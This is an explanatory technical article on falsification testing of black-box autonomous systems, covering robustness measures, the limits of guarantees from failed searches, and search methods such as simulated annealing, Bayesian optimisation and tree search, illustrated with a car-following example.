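# Searching for Failures in Black-Box Autonomous Systems: Guarantees and Their Limits

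## What it means to falsify a black-box system, and what a guarantee could promise

Falsification tests autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and robots, by searching for a simulated run that breaks a safety requirement. The tester writes the requirement precisely enough for a computer to check, then simulates the system many times under chosen conditions. Engineers use the method where a system is too complex for mathematical proof and real-world trials would be dangerous. Researchers call these machines cyber-physical systems, meaning software and physical parts that interact over time.

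A run that breaks the requirement is easy to interpret. When the search finds no such run, the conclusion is much harder to draw and depends on how the tester set up the problem.

### The parts of the problem

The system under test consists of the autonomous system and the simulator or environment it runs in, because safety requirements usually concern both. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a test vehicle that must not collide with pedestrians. Whether it meets that requirement depends on the pedestrians as well as the car.

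The input signal is everything the tester controls during one run, including how other vehicles move, how noisy the sensors are, and where everything starts. Much of this varies over time, so the signal is a curve with infinitely many points. Testers therefore build it from a fixed list of numbers, called control points, and use a simple rule to fill in the values between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a standard simulated car with an automatic transmission. Seven control points set the throttle over a 50-second run and three set the brake, so ten numbers describe a whole test.

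This convenience restricts which inputs the search can try. Ten numbers cannot represent a brief, sharp press of the brake between two control points, so the search will never test one. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes a further difficulty for vehicles that steer by camera. The controller's input is then a stream of images, and the tester cannot choose them freely because they depend on where the car has already driven. Elimelech and colleagues therefore vary a description of the surroundings and let the simulator generate the images. They observe that existing work on autonomous systems has typically considered only simple external quantities, such as the position of a leading car or the direction of the wind.

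The specification is the requirement that every run must satisfy. A counterexample is an input signal whose run violates the specification, and falsification is the search for a counterexample.

In an invented example used throughout, a self-driving car follows another car and must stay at least 5 m behind it for 30 seconds. The tester controls the lead car's acceleration with six control points, each setting it for five seconds. Each control point ranges from 0, the hardest braking the tester allows, to 1, the strongest acceleration. The starting speeds and gap are the same in every run, so a test is a point in the six-dimensional cube $[0,1]^6$. A counterexample is a point for which the gap falls below 5 m during the run.

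ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between tools that test and verify systems of this sort, includes a similar example. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called "chasing cars", in which the tester controls the throttle and brake of the first of five cars and a fixed algorithm drives the other four. One requirement is that all four gaps between the cars stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. In the more constrained version, each of the two inputs has 20 segments, so there are 40 numbers to search over instead of six.

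### Why a network with known weights still counts as a black box

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Large neural networks meet the second condition. A company that has trained a network to drive a car can read every weight in it, but can't tell from those millions or billions of weights whether the gap will stay above 5 m.

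Part of the difficulty is computational. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which covers the same competition's category for neural-network controllers, recall that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case without the running time growing extremely fast as networks get larger. The network also works in a loop with the car. It reads the car's state and issues a command, the car moves, and the network reads the new state, perhaps hundreds of times in a run. A proof has to track all possible states through every pass of that loop. Elimelech and colleagues point out that whether a system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer the question for every system.

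Some learned controllers can still be proved safe. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, a verification tool, took about three seconds to prove that a car-following controller with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance. The proof was easier because CORA had the equations of motion for both cars, the lead car braked in one prescribed way, the starting positions and speeds lay in narrow ranges, and the run lasted only five seconds. On a spacecraft-docking controller with two layers of 256 neurons and a 40-second run, CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the states the craft might reach grew too large to be useful. Proof is therefore worth trying first when the network is small and the equations are trustworthy. For other systems, testers can use black-box testing, which requires only the ability to run the system and observe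 the result.

### Always, eventually, and a number for how close a run came

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a widely used language for writing specifications. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the gap is at least 5 m". Users build longer statements from these with "and", "or" and "not", and with temporal operators. "Always" means that a statement holds at every moment in a given time window, and "eventually" means that it holds at one or more moments in the window. The car-following specification is "always, from 0 to 30 seconds, the gap is at least 5 m".

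The operators can be nested. For example, one chasing-cars requirement is that, for every moment in the first 70 seconds, the distance between the last two cars reaches at least 15 within the following 30 seconds.

A bare verdict of pass or fail gives a search little to go on, since a run that nearly ended in a crash and a run that was never in danger both pass. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number. For a single inequality it is the margin by which the inequality holds. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window and "eventually" takes the largest; "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. A negative result means that the run broke the specification. For an input signal $u$ in the car-following example,

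$$\rho(u) = \min_{0 \le t \le 30} \big(\mathrm{gap}_u(t) - 5\big).$$

Suppose one short run gives gaps of 20, 12, 8 and 9 m. The margins are 15, 7, 3 and 4, so the robustness is the smallest of these, +3. A second run gives gaps of 20, 10 and 4 m, with margins of 15, 5 and −1. Its robustness is −1, so its input signal is a counterexample. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin instead. If the requirement were that the follower comes within 10 m at some moment, the first run's margins would be −10, −2, 2 and 1, and its robustness would be +2.

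Finding a bug is now a minimisation problem. The search looks for the point in $[0,1]^6$ with the lowest $\rho$ and stops as soon as $\rho$ is negative. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes falsification in the same way. Search methods range from random sampling to language models that propose the next test. However, $\rho$ is awkward to minimise because its nested minima and maxima create kinks. Also, when a specification mixes quantities on different scales, such as engine revolutions in the thousands and speed in the tens, the larger one can mask the smaller.

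A positive robustness value shows only that a run met the specification as written. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe two runs of their simulated car, whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Full throttle throughout gives a robustness of −0.21. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives +0.42, because the speed peaks at 119.6 inside the window. The car in the second run passes 120 shortly after the window closes, but the run still meets the specification. A tester who cares about what happens at 21 seconds has to write a different specification.

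Robustness is also a distance measured on the system's output. Elimelech and colleagues explain it as the amount by which one could perturb the whole trajectory before it broke the specification. In the run with a robustness of +3, every gap could shrink by up to 3 m and the run would still pass. Shrinking the gap by that much might take a great deal of extra braking by the lead car, or a slight change in its braking might tip the follower's controller into a different decision and cause a crash. The robustness value alone does not distinguish these cases, which is much of why it is hard to prove anything from a finite set of tests.

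Finally, computers read signals only at separate instants. If the gap dipped below 5 m between the readings of 8 and 9, a check of the readings would miss it. With an "eventually" requirement, the checker can instead report a violation that never occurred, because the system met the requirement between two readings. Khandait and colleagues attribute some unconfirmed counterexamples from one tool, FalCAuN, to the fact that it evaluates specifications only at discrete instants.

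### Any failure, the likeliest failure, and how often failures happen

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks. Falsification asks for any input signal that breaks the specification. Most-likely failure analysis asks for the counterexample with the highest probability density under some model of the world. Failure probability estimation asks how often a run fails when inputs come from that model. With $p(u)$ for the density of input signals,

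$$\text{find } u \text{ with } \rho(u) < 0; \qquad \max_{u:\,\rho(u)<0} p(u); \qquad P_{\text{fail}} = \Pr_{u \sim p}\big[\rho(u) < 0\big].$$

Falsification is convenient because it needs no probabilities, but without them it can return failures that are unlikely in practice. For example, a search may find a failure in which the lead car alternates between full acceleration and full braking every five seconds. The failure is real, but perhaps no driver behaves like that. The other two tasks need a distribution $p$, which has to come from experts or data, and their answers are only as good as $p$.

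Call the set of all counterexamples in the search space the falsifying set, and its share of the space the falsifying volume. This volume can differ greatly from the failure probability. Suppose the falsifying volume in the car-following example is 1%. If every point of the cube is equally likely, the failure probability is also 1%. But if every counterexample involves braking so violent that it occurs on one trip in 100,000, the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, even though the falsifying set is the same. The failure probability can also exceed the falsifying volume, if the counterexamples lie in a tiny corner of the cube that contains the most common driving.

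Finding the most likely failure also does not establish how often the system fails. Any single continuous signal has probability zero, and its density only ranks it against other signals. This ranking helps an engineer decide which fault to repair first, but Corso and colleagues treat the failure probability as the quantity that matters for acceptance and certification.

### What a counterexample settles and an empty search does not

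One failing run is enough to show that a system can fail, and anyone with the same simulator can check it by replaying the input signal. This shows only that the simulated system can fail. Whether a real car would do the same depends on how faithful the simulator is, which searching inside the simulator cannot establish. Numerical simulation also introduces errors of its own. When a simulated run appears to break a specification, CORA repeats it with a method that bounds those errors before it reports a violation, since, as Sasaki and colleagues put it, "simulations are not sound".

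A claim that a system cannot fail covers every point in the search space. There are infinitely many, and a thousand tests check only a thousand of them. The simulated car with the speed limit of 120 shows how badly the number of tests can mislead. Khandait and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, ten trials of uniformly random inputs, each with a budget of 1,500 simulations, found no violation of that requirement. Yet holding the throttle fully open violates it, and most drivers would try that first. Random inputs rarely keep the throttle near its maximum and the brake near zero for long enough.

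Searches that seek lower robustness do better on average, but they also miss counterexamples. For its experiments, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* used formulas that simulated annealing, a randomised search of this kind, had falsified in 55% to 90% of attempts. Depending on the formula, 10% to 45% of attempts therefore missed a counterexample that existed.

Researchers differ on how much can be learned from a search that finds no failures. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system's safety increases with additional sampling. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, writes that one of the big problems of the method is that a failed attempt yields very little information. Both can be right because they assume different background knowledge. A tester who draws independent samples from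 a known distribution gains some information about the failure probability. But if an optimiser chose the points and nothing is known about the system's behaviour between them, the tester learns very little about the rest of the space.

Waga's method learns a finite-state model of the system from test runs, checks the model against the specification, and then tests whether the model and the system agree. If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states in the system, a suitable version of this agreement test can prove that the system satisfies the specification. Without such a limit, the method can wrongly conclude that it does.

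### Four things that "we found nothing" can mean

A search method is asymptotically complete, or probabilistically complete, if, whenever a counterexample of the kind it covers exists, it finds one with probability 1 as the number of tests grows without limit. Bhatia and Frazzoli (2008) point out in *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* that such a search is inconclusive if stopped early. For example, suppose the six control points are sampled uniformly at random and the falsifying volume is a fraction $v$ of the search space. The chance that $N$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-v)^N$, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows for any positive $v$. If $v$ is 1%, a thousand tests all miss with a probability of about 0.00004. If $v$ is one in a million, that probability is 0.999. The search is asymptotically complete in both cases, and the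 tester, who does not know $v$, cannot tell which case applies.

Bhatia and Frazzoli define resolution completeness using a sequence of ever larger families of input signals that approach the full set. For each family, the algorithm must stop after finitely many steps, either with a counterexample or with a proof that no signal in that family reaches an unsafe state. (Strictly, the proof covers the interior of the set of reachable states but not its boundary.) In their construction, a finer resolution allows larger inputs, up to the maximum. In the car-following example, one level might contain every signal that stays within 90% of the lead car's range, measured from the middle of the scale. A proof at that level would rule out failures from all of those signals, including the ones nobody simulated, but would leave open a failure that needs the last 10%. The algorithms work from the system's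 equations, which must be linear, so the guarantee does not yet extend to black boxes.

A statistical bound puts an upper limit on the probability of failure. The tester draws inputs independently from a stated distribution, counts the failures, and concludes, for instance, with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a hundred fails. This requires no knowledge of the system's internals. But the draws must come from the stated distribution, so a search that steers towards failures invalidates the bound unless the tester corrects for the steering. A system that meets the bound in this example could still fail on close to 10,000 of a million trips.

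Empirical testing means running tests and reporting the results, with no valid bound on how the system would behave on untested inputs. For example, the main results of the ARCH-COMP falsification category are how many of ten trials found a counterexample and how many simulations the successful trials took. These figures are good evidence about which tools find faults quickly on those benchmarks.

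Testers sometimes also measure coverage, or how well the tests fill the search space. One measure that Corso and colleagues discuss is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test. Suppose a tester of the car-following system tries all 64 combinations of hardest braking and strongest acceleration. These tests are the corners of a cube whose sides have length 1. The largest empty ball is centred in the cube and contains everything except the corners, so the dispersion is about 1.22 in straight-line distance. More tests would shrink the ball, but the tester can rule out a failure inside even a very small empty ball only by knowing how fast robustness can change between neighbouring input signals.

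## How search methods look for a failing run

A search for a counterexample is a loop. The method picks an input signal, the simulator runs the system on it, a monitor computes the robustness, and the method uses the results so far to pick the next signal. Some methods fix every control point before the run begins and use only the resulting robustness. Others build a run a few seconds at a time, so they usually must read the simulator's state and return to it later.

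### Choosing the whole signal at once

As Corso and colleagues note, methods that choose the whole signal only need the simulator to return a safety value for a given input, so they work even when the simulator's state is unavailable for technical or privacy reasons. But the search space grows exponentially with the length of the run. If each control point in the car-following example had only ten settings, six control points would give a million signals and twelve would give a trillion.

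Simulated annealing is a random walk through this space that favours lower robustness. From the current point $x$ it proposes another point $x'$, simulates it, and stops if the robustness is negative. Otherwise it moves to $x'$ with probability

$$\min\big\{1,\ \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\rho(x')-\rho(x)]\big)\big\}.$$

The walk therefore always moves to a proposed point if its robustness is lower, and sometimes moves even if its robustness is higher. These worse moves let it leave a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. $\beta$ starts small and grows, so worse moves become rarer as the search goes on.

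The proposals must also stay within the allowed range of inputs, the cube $[0,1]^6$. A proposal drawn from a normal distribution around $x$ can fall outside it. The hit-and-run scheme avoids this by drawing a random direction $d$, working out which values of $\alpha$ keep the proposal $x+\alpha d$ inside the cube, and drawing $\alpha$ from that range.

Suppose the car-following search starts with all six control points at 0.5, which here means steady speed, and the gap never falls below 14 m. The robustness is then +9. The first random direction is (0.2, −0.4, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3, −0.2). The third control point reaches a limit first, at $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=-1$, so the search draws $\alpha$ between those values and gets 0.6. The table shows the walk through four tests, using invented robustness values, and $\beta$ rises from 0.5 to 1 after the second test.

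| Test | Proposed control points | Robustness | Chance of moving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62, 0.26, 0.20, 0.56, 0.68, 0.38 | +6 | 1 | moves |
| 2 | 0.57, 0.46, 0.30, 0.31, 0.73, 0.53 | +7.5 | 0.47 | moves |
| 3 | 0.67, 0.66, 0.50, 0.41, 0.63, 0.43 | +10 | 0.08 | stays at point 2 |
| 4 | 0.92, 0.21, 0.05, 0.06, 0.78, 0.48 | −0.4 | – | counterexample |

In test 4, the lead car accelerates for five seconds, so the follower reaches a high speed. The lead car then brakes hard for fifteen seconds, and the gap falls to 4.6 m. A real search would usually need far more than four tests.

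The second test shows a weakness of hit-and-run moves. The walk is then at point 1, where the second control point is already down to 0.26. Because it reaches zero first, it limits how far all six control points can move backwards along the line. Corso and colleagues describe a refinement that draws a separate $\alpha$ for each dimension, so a tightly constrained control point no longer limits the others. Another refinement puts the walk inside an outer loop that varies the number of control points, because some failures depend on how quickly the input changes.

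Annealing does badly where the robustness is flat. If $\rho(x')=\rho(x)$, the walk moves to $x'$ with probability 1 whatever $\beta$ is, so it wanders at random until it reaches a slope.

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of signals instead of a single point. In each generation they favour the signals with the lowest robustness, combine pairs of them (crossover) and make random changes (mutation). In the car-following example, crossover might join the first three control points of one signal to the last three of another, or average the two signals. Evolutionary algorithms can also handle discrete choices, such as whether it is raining, because a signal can include yes-or-no entries as well as real numbers. Corso and colleagues write that these algorithms lack convergence guarantees and rely largely on heuristics, but can work well in very large input spaces.

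Evolutionary search can also evolve descriptions of failures. Each member of the population is a short temporal-logic formula about the input, such as "the lead car accelerates and then brakes hard within ten seconds". The search looks for a formula that only counterexamples satisfy, though it need not cover all of them. It scores each formula by the average robustness of the signals that satisfy it. An engineer gets a readable rule as well as a list of numbers, but generating signals that satisfy an arbitrary formula is hard in general.

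The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, CMA-ES, replaces crossover with a probability distribution. It draws a batch of points from a multivariate bell curve, ranks them by robustness, and moves the centre of the curve towards a weighted average of the best ones. It also reshapes the curve to stretch along directions in which recent moves succeeded. If the best signals combine early acceleration with later braking, the next batch will tend to vary those control points together. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the points, so rescaling the whole robustness function doesn't affect it, but it gets no guidance from a batch in which every point has the same robustness.

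The cross-entropy method also learns a distribution, with a different update. In round $k$ it draws $N$ signals from a distribution $q(x;\theta_k)$, where $\theta_k$ stands for adjustable parameters such as a mean and a spread. It sets a threshold $\varepsilon_k$ so that a chosen fraction of the signals, often between 1% and 20%, have robustness below it. Then it refits the distribution to those signals:

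$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\max_\theta \sum_{i:\,\rho(x_i)<\varepsilon_k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i;\theta_k)}\,\log q(x_i;\theta).$$

The fraction $p/q$ corrects for drawing signals from $q$ when the real world would draw them from $p$. It matters when estimating a failure probability by importance sampling, which is where the method comes from. A tester who wants only a counterexample can leave it out. If the fraction is left out and $q$ is a bell curve, the new mean is the average of the signals kept. Suppose the search draws 200 car-following signals and keeps the 20 with the lowest robustness. If their second control point averages 0.25, the bell curve for that control point is centred on 0.25 in the next round.

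Without the moving threshold, an early round with no failures would leave nothing to fit. The choice of distribution can still mislead the search. If some failures need braking early in the run and others need it late, a single bell curve fitted to both groups is centred between them, where there may be no failures. Distributions made of flat pieces can represent separate regions, but they have many more parameters to fit. Researchers reduce that number by treating groups of dimensions separately.

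### Fitting a cheap model to past runs

When each simulation takes minutes or hours, it can be worth using computing time to choose the next test. Bayesian optimisation does this with a surrogate model, an approximation of the robustness function that is quick to evaluate. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted robustness $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for any untested signal $x$. The standard deviation is small near past tests and larger far from them.

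Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, start with random tests, twice as many as there are control points. If none fails, they fit the Gaussian process and use a formula called an acquisition function to choose the next test. Then they simulate that test, add the result to the data, and fit the model again. Two of their acquisition functions are

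$$\text{minimise } \mu(x)-\kappa\,\sigma(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{maximise } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The expression on the left is a lower confidence bound, and a larger $\kappa$ sends the search to less certain places. Ramezani and colleagues set $\kappa=\sqrt{0.125\log(2j+1)}$ after $j$ simulations. The expression on the right is the predicted probability that robustness falls below a target $\tau$. With $\tau=0$ it is the predicted probability of a failure.

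After 20 car-following tests, a search might have two candidate signals for the next test. Signal A has a predicted robustness of 2 with standard deviation 1, and signal B has a predicted robustness of 4 with standard deviation 5. Signal A would be selected on the predictions alone. But $\kappa$ is about 0.68, so the lower bounds are about 1.3 for A and 0.6 for B, and the formula selects B. B also has the higher predicted probability of failure, at 21% against 2%.

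The search can sometimes test a candidate other than the top one. In *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) spread a set of candidates evenly over the space and compute each one's predicted probability of failure. They then draw the next test at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its probability. In the example above, B would be about nine times as likely as A to be tested next.

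Silvetti and colleagues also let the times of the control points vary. Their toy system copies its input to its output and fails if the input stays below 0.2 until time 0.51 and above 0.8 from time 0.55 onwards. If the control points are evenly spaced, the grid must be fairly fine before one of them falls in the short interval where the jump must happen. A single movable control point can be placed there directly. But each movable point adds two unknowns, a time and a value, so the method starts with constant signals and adds control points only when simpler signals have not produced a failure.

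The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests multiplies the work by about eight. Gaussian processes also work poorly in many dimensions. Most of the space is then far from any test, and the uncertainty is greatest at the edges, so the acquisition function keeps selecting points there.

Ramezani and colleagues study two changes to the standard method. The first, TuRBO, fits its model only inside a box, or trust region, centred on the best point so far. It doubles the box after several improvements in a row, halves it after several tests in a row without improvement, and starts a new one if the box becomes too small. The second, πBO, lets the tester supply a guess about where failures lie. It multiplies the acquisition function by that guess raised to a power that shrinks as tests accumulate, so a wrong guess loses influence.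 In their experiments, the guess was that failures lie near the edges.

Each method had 20 attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,000 simulations per attempt. On three requirements for the simulated automatic transmission, with 40 control values, standard Bayesian optimisation found no failure in any of its 60 attempts, while every version of TuRBO found one in at least 19 of 20 attempts on each requirement. These failures lay away from the corners and edges of the search space. On another transmission requirement, with ten control values, the standard method found a failure every time, after 47 simulations on average, but the versions of TuRBO did so in only four to seven of 20 attempts. A simple method that alternates between corner points and random points needed five simulations.

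The guess about edges also had mixed results. On one requirement with ten control values, it raised the success rate from 3 in 20 to 20 in 20, even though the failures were not at the edges, because the guess's influence faded early enough. On the three requirements with 40 control values, πBO succeeded once in 60 attempts. A method can miss reachable failures in every attempt because it looks in the wrong part of the space, and repeating it 20 times does not reveal the mistake. Running several methods that search differently is a better check than running one method for longer.

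### Building a run step by step

The lead car's best next move depends on what the follower has done so far. If the follower is already close and travelling fast, a few seconds of braking may be enough to cause a failure. A search method can use this only if it has information from during the run, not just the final robustness. In this setting, researchers usually call the tester's input at each step a disturbance.

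The rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT, comes from robot motion planning. Each node of the tree is a state that the simulator has reached, and each branch is the disturbance that led there. In the car-following example a state might consist of the gap and the speeds of the two cars. One round works as follows:

1. The method draws a random target state, such as a gap of 6 m with the follower at 25 m/s and the lead car at 10 m/s.
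2. It finds the existing node closest to that target.
3. It looks for a disturbance that moves the simulation from that node towards the target. With a black box it may simply try several accelerations and keep the one that lands closest.
4. It simulates that short step and adds the new state to the tree.

The search ends when a new node violates the specification or the budget runs out. Random targets make the tree grow towards unexplored parts of the state space. Many runs share the same opening seconds, which the simulator computes only once.

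This saving depends on access to the simulator's state. The method needs to read the state to measure distances and to start simulations from a node in the middle of an old run. If the simulator cannot load a saved state, the method can replay all the disturbances from the beginning. Replay takes longer, and it reaches the same node only if the simulation is deterministic. Random sensor noise that the tester does not control will make the replayed run reach a different state.

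RRT gets stuck when the system can reach only a small part of the state space. Many random targets are then unreachable, and the node nearest to a target is often on the boundary of the reachable region and cannot be extended any closer. One remedy adds a penalty to a node's distance each time an attempt to extend it adds nothing new, so that the search selects other nodes. Straight-line distance can also be a poor guide, because two states can be numerically close while no disturbance leads from one to the other. Long runs may need very large trees. Elimelech and colleagues point out that planning methods of this kind suit requirements that a run breaks at a definite moment, such as "never collide". For a requirement such as "reach the end of the track", every partial run has yet to succeed, so a partial violation does not help guide the search.

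A tree search can also store input segments instead of states. Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, build each signal from constant segments and try coarse ones first. At the coarsest level, each input stays at its minimum or maximum value for a long stretch. The next level adds the midpoint, and the one after that adds the quarter points. The search moves to finer values, and usually shorter segments, as it uses up the coarse ones. After each new segment, it computes upper and lower bounds on the complete run's robustness. A negative upper bound means the run has already failed. If the lower bound is positive, no continuation can fail, so the search abandons the signal. For example, if a car must stay below 120 during the first 20 seconds, the search can drop any run that has done so.

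This method needs only the output of a partial run, which it can get by simulating from the start. It favors extreme, slowly changing inputs, which assumes that failures are more likely to lie there. The finest levels hold thousands of possible segments, so a failure that needs several precise values in a row can still take a very long time to find.

Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort on the branches that have given good results. It first walks down the tree from the root, choosing a disturbance at each node, until it reaches a leaf. There it adds a new disturbance. It completes the run from that point with a simple policy, often random choices, and uses the result to update the average score of every node on the path. A common rule for choosing disturbance $a$ on the way down is to maximise

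$$\bar R_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar R_a$ is the average reward after choosing $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has chosen it, and $n$ is the number of visits to the node. The square root is large for disturbances that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how much this counts.

A continuous disturbance has infinitely many possible values, so a tree search would never try the same one twice. Some versions divide the range into a few values or regions. Others add new values to a node only as its number of visits grows. Corso and colleagues describe a method that combines tree search with an optimiser such as simulated annealing. The tree chooses a region for each control point, and the optimiser finds the best signal within those regions. The combination helped CMA-ES less than it helped annealing, because CMA-ES already has its own way of exploring.

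Like RRT, tree search needs to resume from a node or replay the disturbances that led to it. It can still work when the state is hidden, because each node can represent the list of disturbances so far.

### Adaptive stress testing and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next disturbance from the current situation, by rewarding good outcomes. Adaptive stress testing frames the search for the most likely failure in this way. At each step $t$, the simulator is in state $s_t$ and the tester applies disturbance $x_t$. As a quantity to maximise, the reward is

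$$R(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure,}\\[2pt] -\lambda & \text{if time has run out without a failure,}\\[2pt] \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a large penalty and $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability, or probability density, of the disturbance in that state. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely one. If $\lambda$ is large enough, any failing run beats any safe run.

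Suppose that in each five-second block the lead car brakes as hard as possible with probability 0.001, brakes moderately with probability 0.2, and drives gently with probability 0.5. One run fails after a single block of hardest braking, for a reward of $\ln 0.001$, about −6.9. Another fails after three blocks of moderate braking, for a reward of $3\ln 0.2$, about −4.8. The method ranks the second run higher because it is eight times as likely. A run with six blocks of gentle driving would get about −4.2, but it doesn't end in failure, so the penalty $\lambda=100$ lowers its total to about −104.

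Two safe runs with equally likely disturbances get the same reward, even if one nearly ended in a crash. Until the search finds its first failure, the reward pushes it towards ordinary driving, where failures are rarest. A tester can reduce this problem by making the penalty depend on how close the vehicles came. Corso and colleagues describe this miss distance as a common cost function for collision avoidance.

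Adaptive stress testing can use either Monte Carlo tree search or a neural network to choose disturbances. A deep Q-network, which scores each option separately, works when there is a short list of possible disturbances. For continuous disturbances, the network outputs either a disturbance or the parameters of a distribution to sample one from. Training makes the network more likely to choose disturbances that are followed by high rewards.

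A learned policy can handle long runs because it does not store every sequence separately. It can also handle random events that the tester does not control. Many of the training algorithms need little control over the simulator, which only has to return to the start and advance one step at a time. But they normally need to observe the state after every step, and large simulators often do not expose it. One version instead uses a recurrent network, which has an internal memory and takes the starting conditions and the previous disturbance as inputs, so it does not need the simulator's state.

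These methods can need a great many simulations, and training can be unstable. When training ends without finding a failure, the tester may not be able to tell whether the system is safe or the policy was poorly trained.

### When robustness points the wrong way

All of these methods work better when robustness falls gradually on the way to a failure. Ernst and colleagues call robustness only a heuristic score, since steps that lower it need not lead to a counterexample. For an "always" requirement, robustness is a minimum over time, so it ignores much of the run. In the car-following example, it depends only on the moment when the cars are closest. If that moment comes at 12 seconds, small changes to the control points for the last 15 seconds will usually leave robustness unchanged, which gives the search no information about those points.

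Discrete outputs make this worse. Ramezani and colleagues tested a requirement that forbids one sequence of gears: first gear in the opening second, second gear from 2 to 4 seconds, third from 5 to 7 and again from 8 to 10, and second from 12 to 15. A gear either matches or does not, so every safe run has the same positive robustness, whether it matches four of the five intervals or none. Standard Bayesian optimisation never found the forbidden sequence in 20 attempts. TuRBO found it in 25% to 45% of attempts, depending on the acquisition function. The method that alternates corner points with random points uses no model and found it in 30%.

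Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, describe such functions as plateaus with narrow valleys. Their tool, SITAR, lays a grid over the input signals and moves between neighbouring grid points. It keeps a Tabu list of signals it has already simulated and does not return to them, so it does not use up its simulations circling on a plateau. It sometimes accepts a worse neighbour, and it restarts from a random point when progress stops. If none of the signals it tries causes a failure, SITAR can refine the grid. The plateau still has no slope to guide the search, so the search still has to land in a valley.

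The scale problem arises when a specification combines quantities with different units. Consider a car whose engine must always stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute and whose speed must always stay below 120. With "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two margins. Suppose run A has margins of 2,000 for the engine and 20 for speed, and run B has margins of 100 and 25. The robustness is 20 for A and 25 for B, so a search moves towards A, even though B is very close to breaking the engine limit. The engine margin has no effect on the robustness until it falls below the speed margin. With "or", the robustness is the larger margin, so the speed margin would have no effect in either run.

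Dividing each margin by its limit fixes this example. Run A then has margins of 0.42 and 0.17, run B has margins of 0.02 and 0.21, and the search correctly moves towards B. In general, as Corso and colleagues note, rescaling a quantity requires knowing its range, which the tester may not know in advance.

Another remedy computes a separate robustness for each quantity and treats the choice between quantities as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the search works on one quantity, and over time it gives more rounds to those where it has made progress. A measure called QB-robustness uses numerical margins for selected parts of the formula and true-or-false verdicts for the rest, so the search never compares revolutions with speed. A tree search over the structure of the formula decides which part to measure numerically.

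Some researchers smooth the function by replacing its sharp minima and maxima with gradual approximations, or by minimising $-\exp(-\rho)$ instead of $\rho$. Others add causal information, as a network of probabilities linking the system's variables, so that the score reflects which variables can cause a failure. This approach requires knowledge that someone testing a true black box may not have.

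### Searching over surroundings

Annealing, the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation normally work on a fixed number of continuous values, each with its own range. A system's surroundings fit badly into such a list of control points because they can contain a varying number of objects, and features that are either present or absent. Elimelech and colleagues vary the obstacles on a self-driving car's track using an approach called meta-planning, which makes small changes to a scene and searches over the results.

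Each node of the search tree holds a complete simulated test, with the surroundings, the car's path through them, and everything its sensor recorded. To extend a node, the method replaces one or more obstacles and simulates again. The car drives exactly as before until its sensor first detects a change, so the simulator only has to recompute the run from that moment on. Changing an obstacle near the end of the track therefore takes much less computation than a full run.

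Versions of the method differ in how they choose which node to extend. The greedy version picks the test in which the car came closest to a collision. The RRT versions do this 80% of the time and otherwise draw a random scene and extend the node most similar to it. Full RRT compares both the obstacles and the car's paths, so it has to simulate the random scene as well. Simplified RRT avoids this simulation by comparing only the obstacles.

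In the experiment, a neural network steered a simulated car along a winding track, using images from a laser scanner. Elimelech and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning until its behaviour stopped improving. The search had to place three round obstacles so that the car collided. The easy, medium and hard versions of the task differed only in track length, since a longer track gave more places to put the obstacles. Each method made 20 attempts on each track. The table gives the average number of scenes tested before a failure, followed by the average number of control steps simulated.

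| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random scenes | 84 / 3,009 | 182 / 11,564 | 240 / 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 / 3,457 | 193 / 12,586 | 211 / 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 / 2,199 | 123 / 7,901 | 156 / 14,411 |
| Random tree, any replacement | 117 / 3,731 | 135 / 7,192 | 195 / 14,547 |
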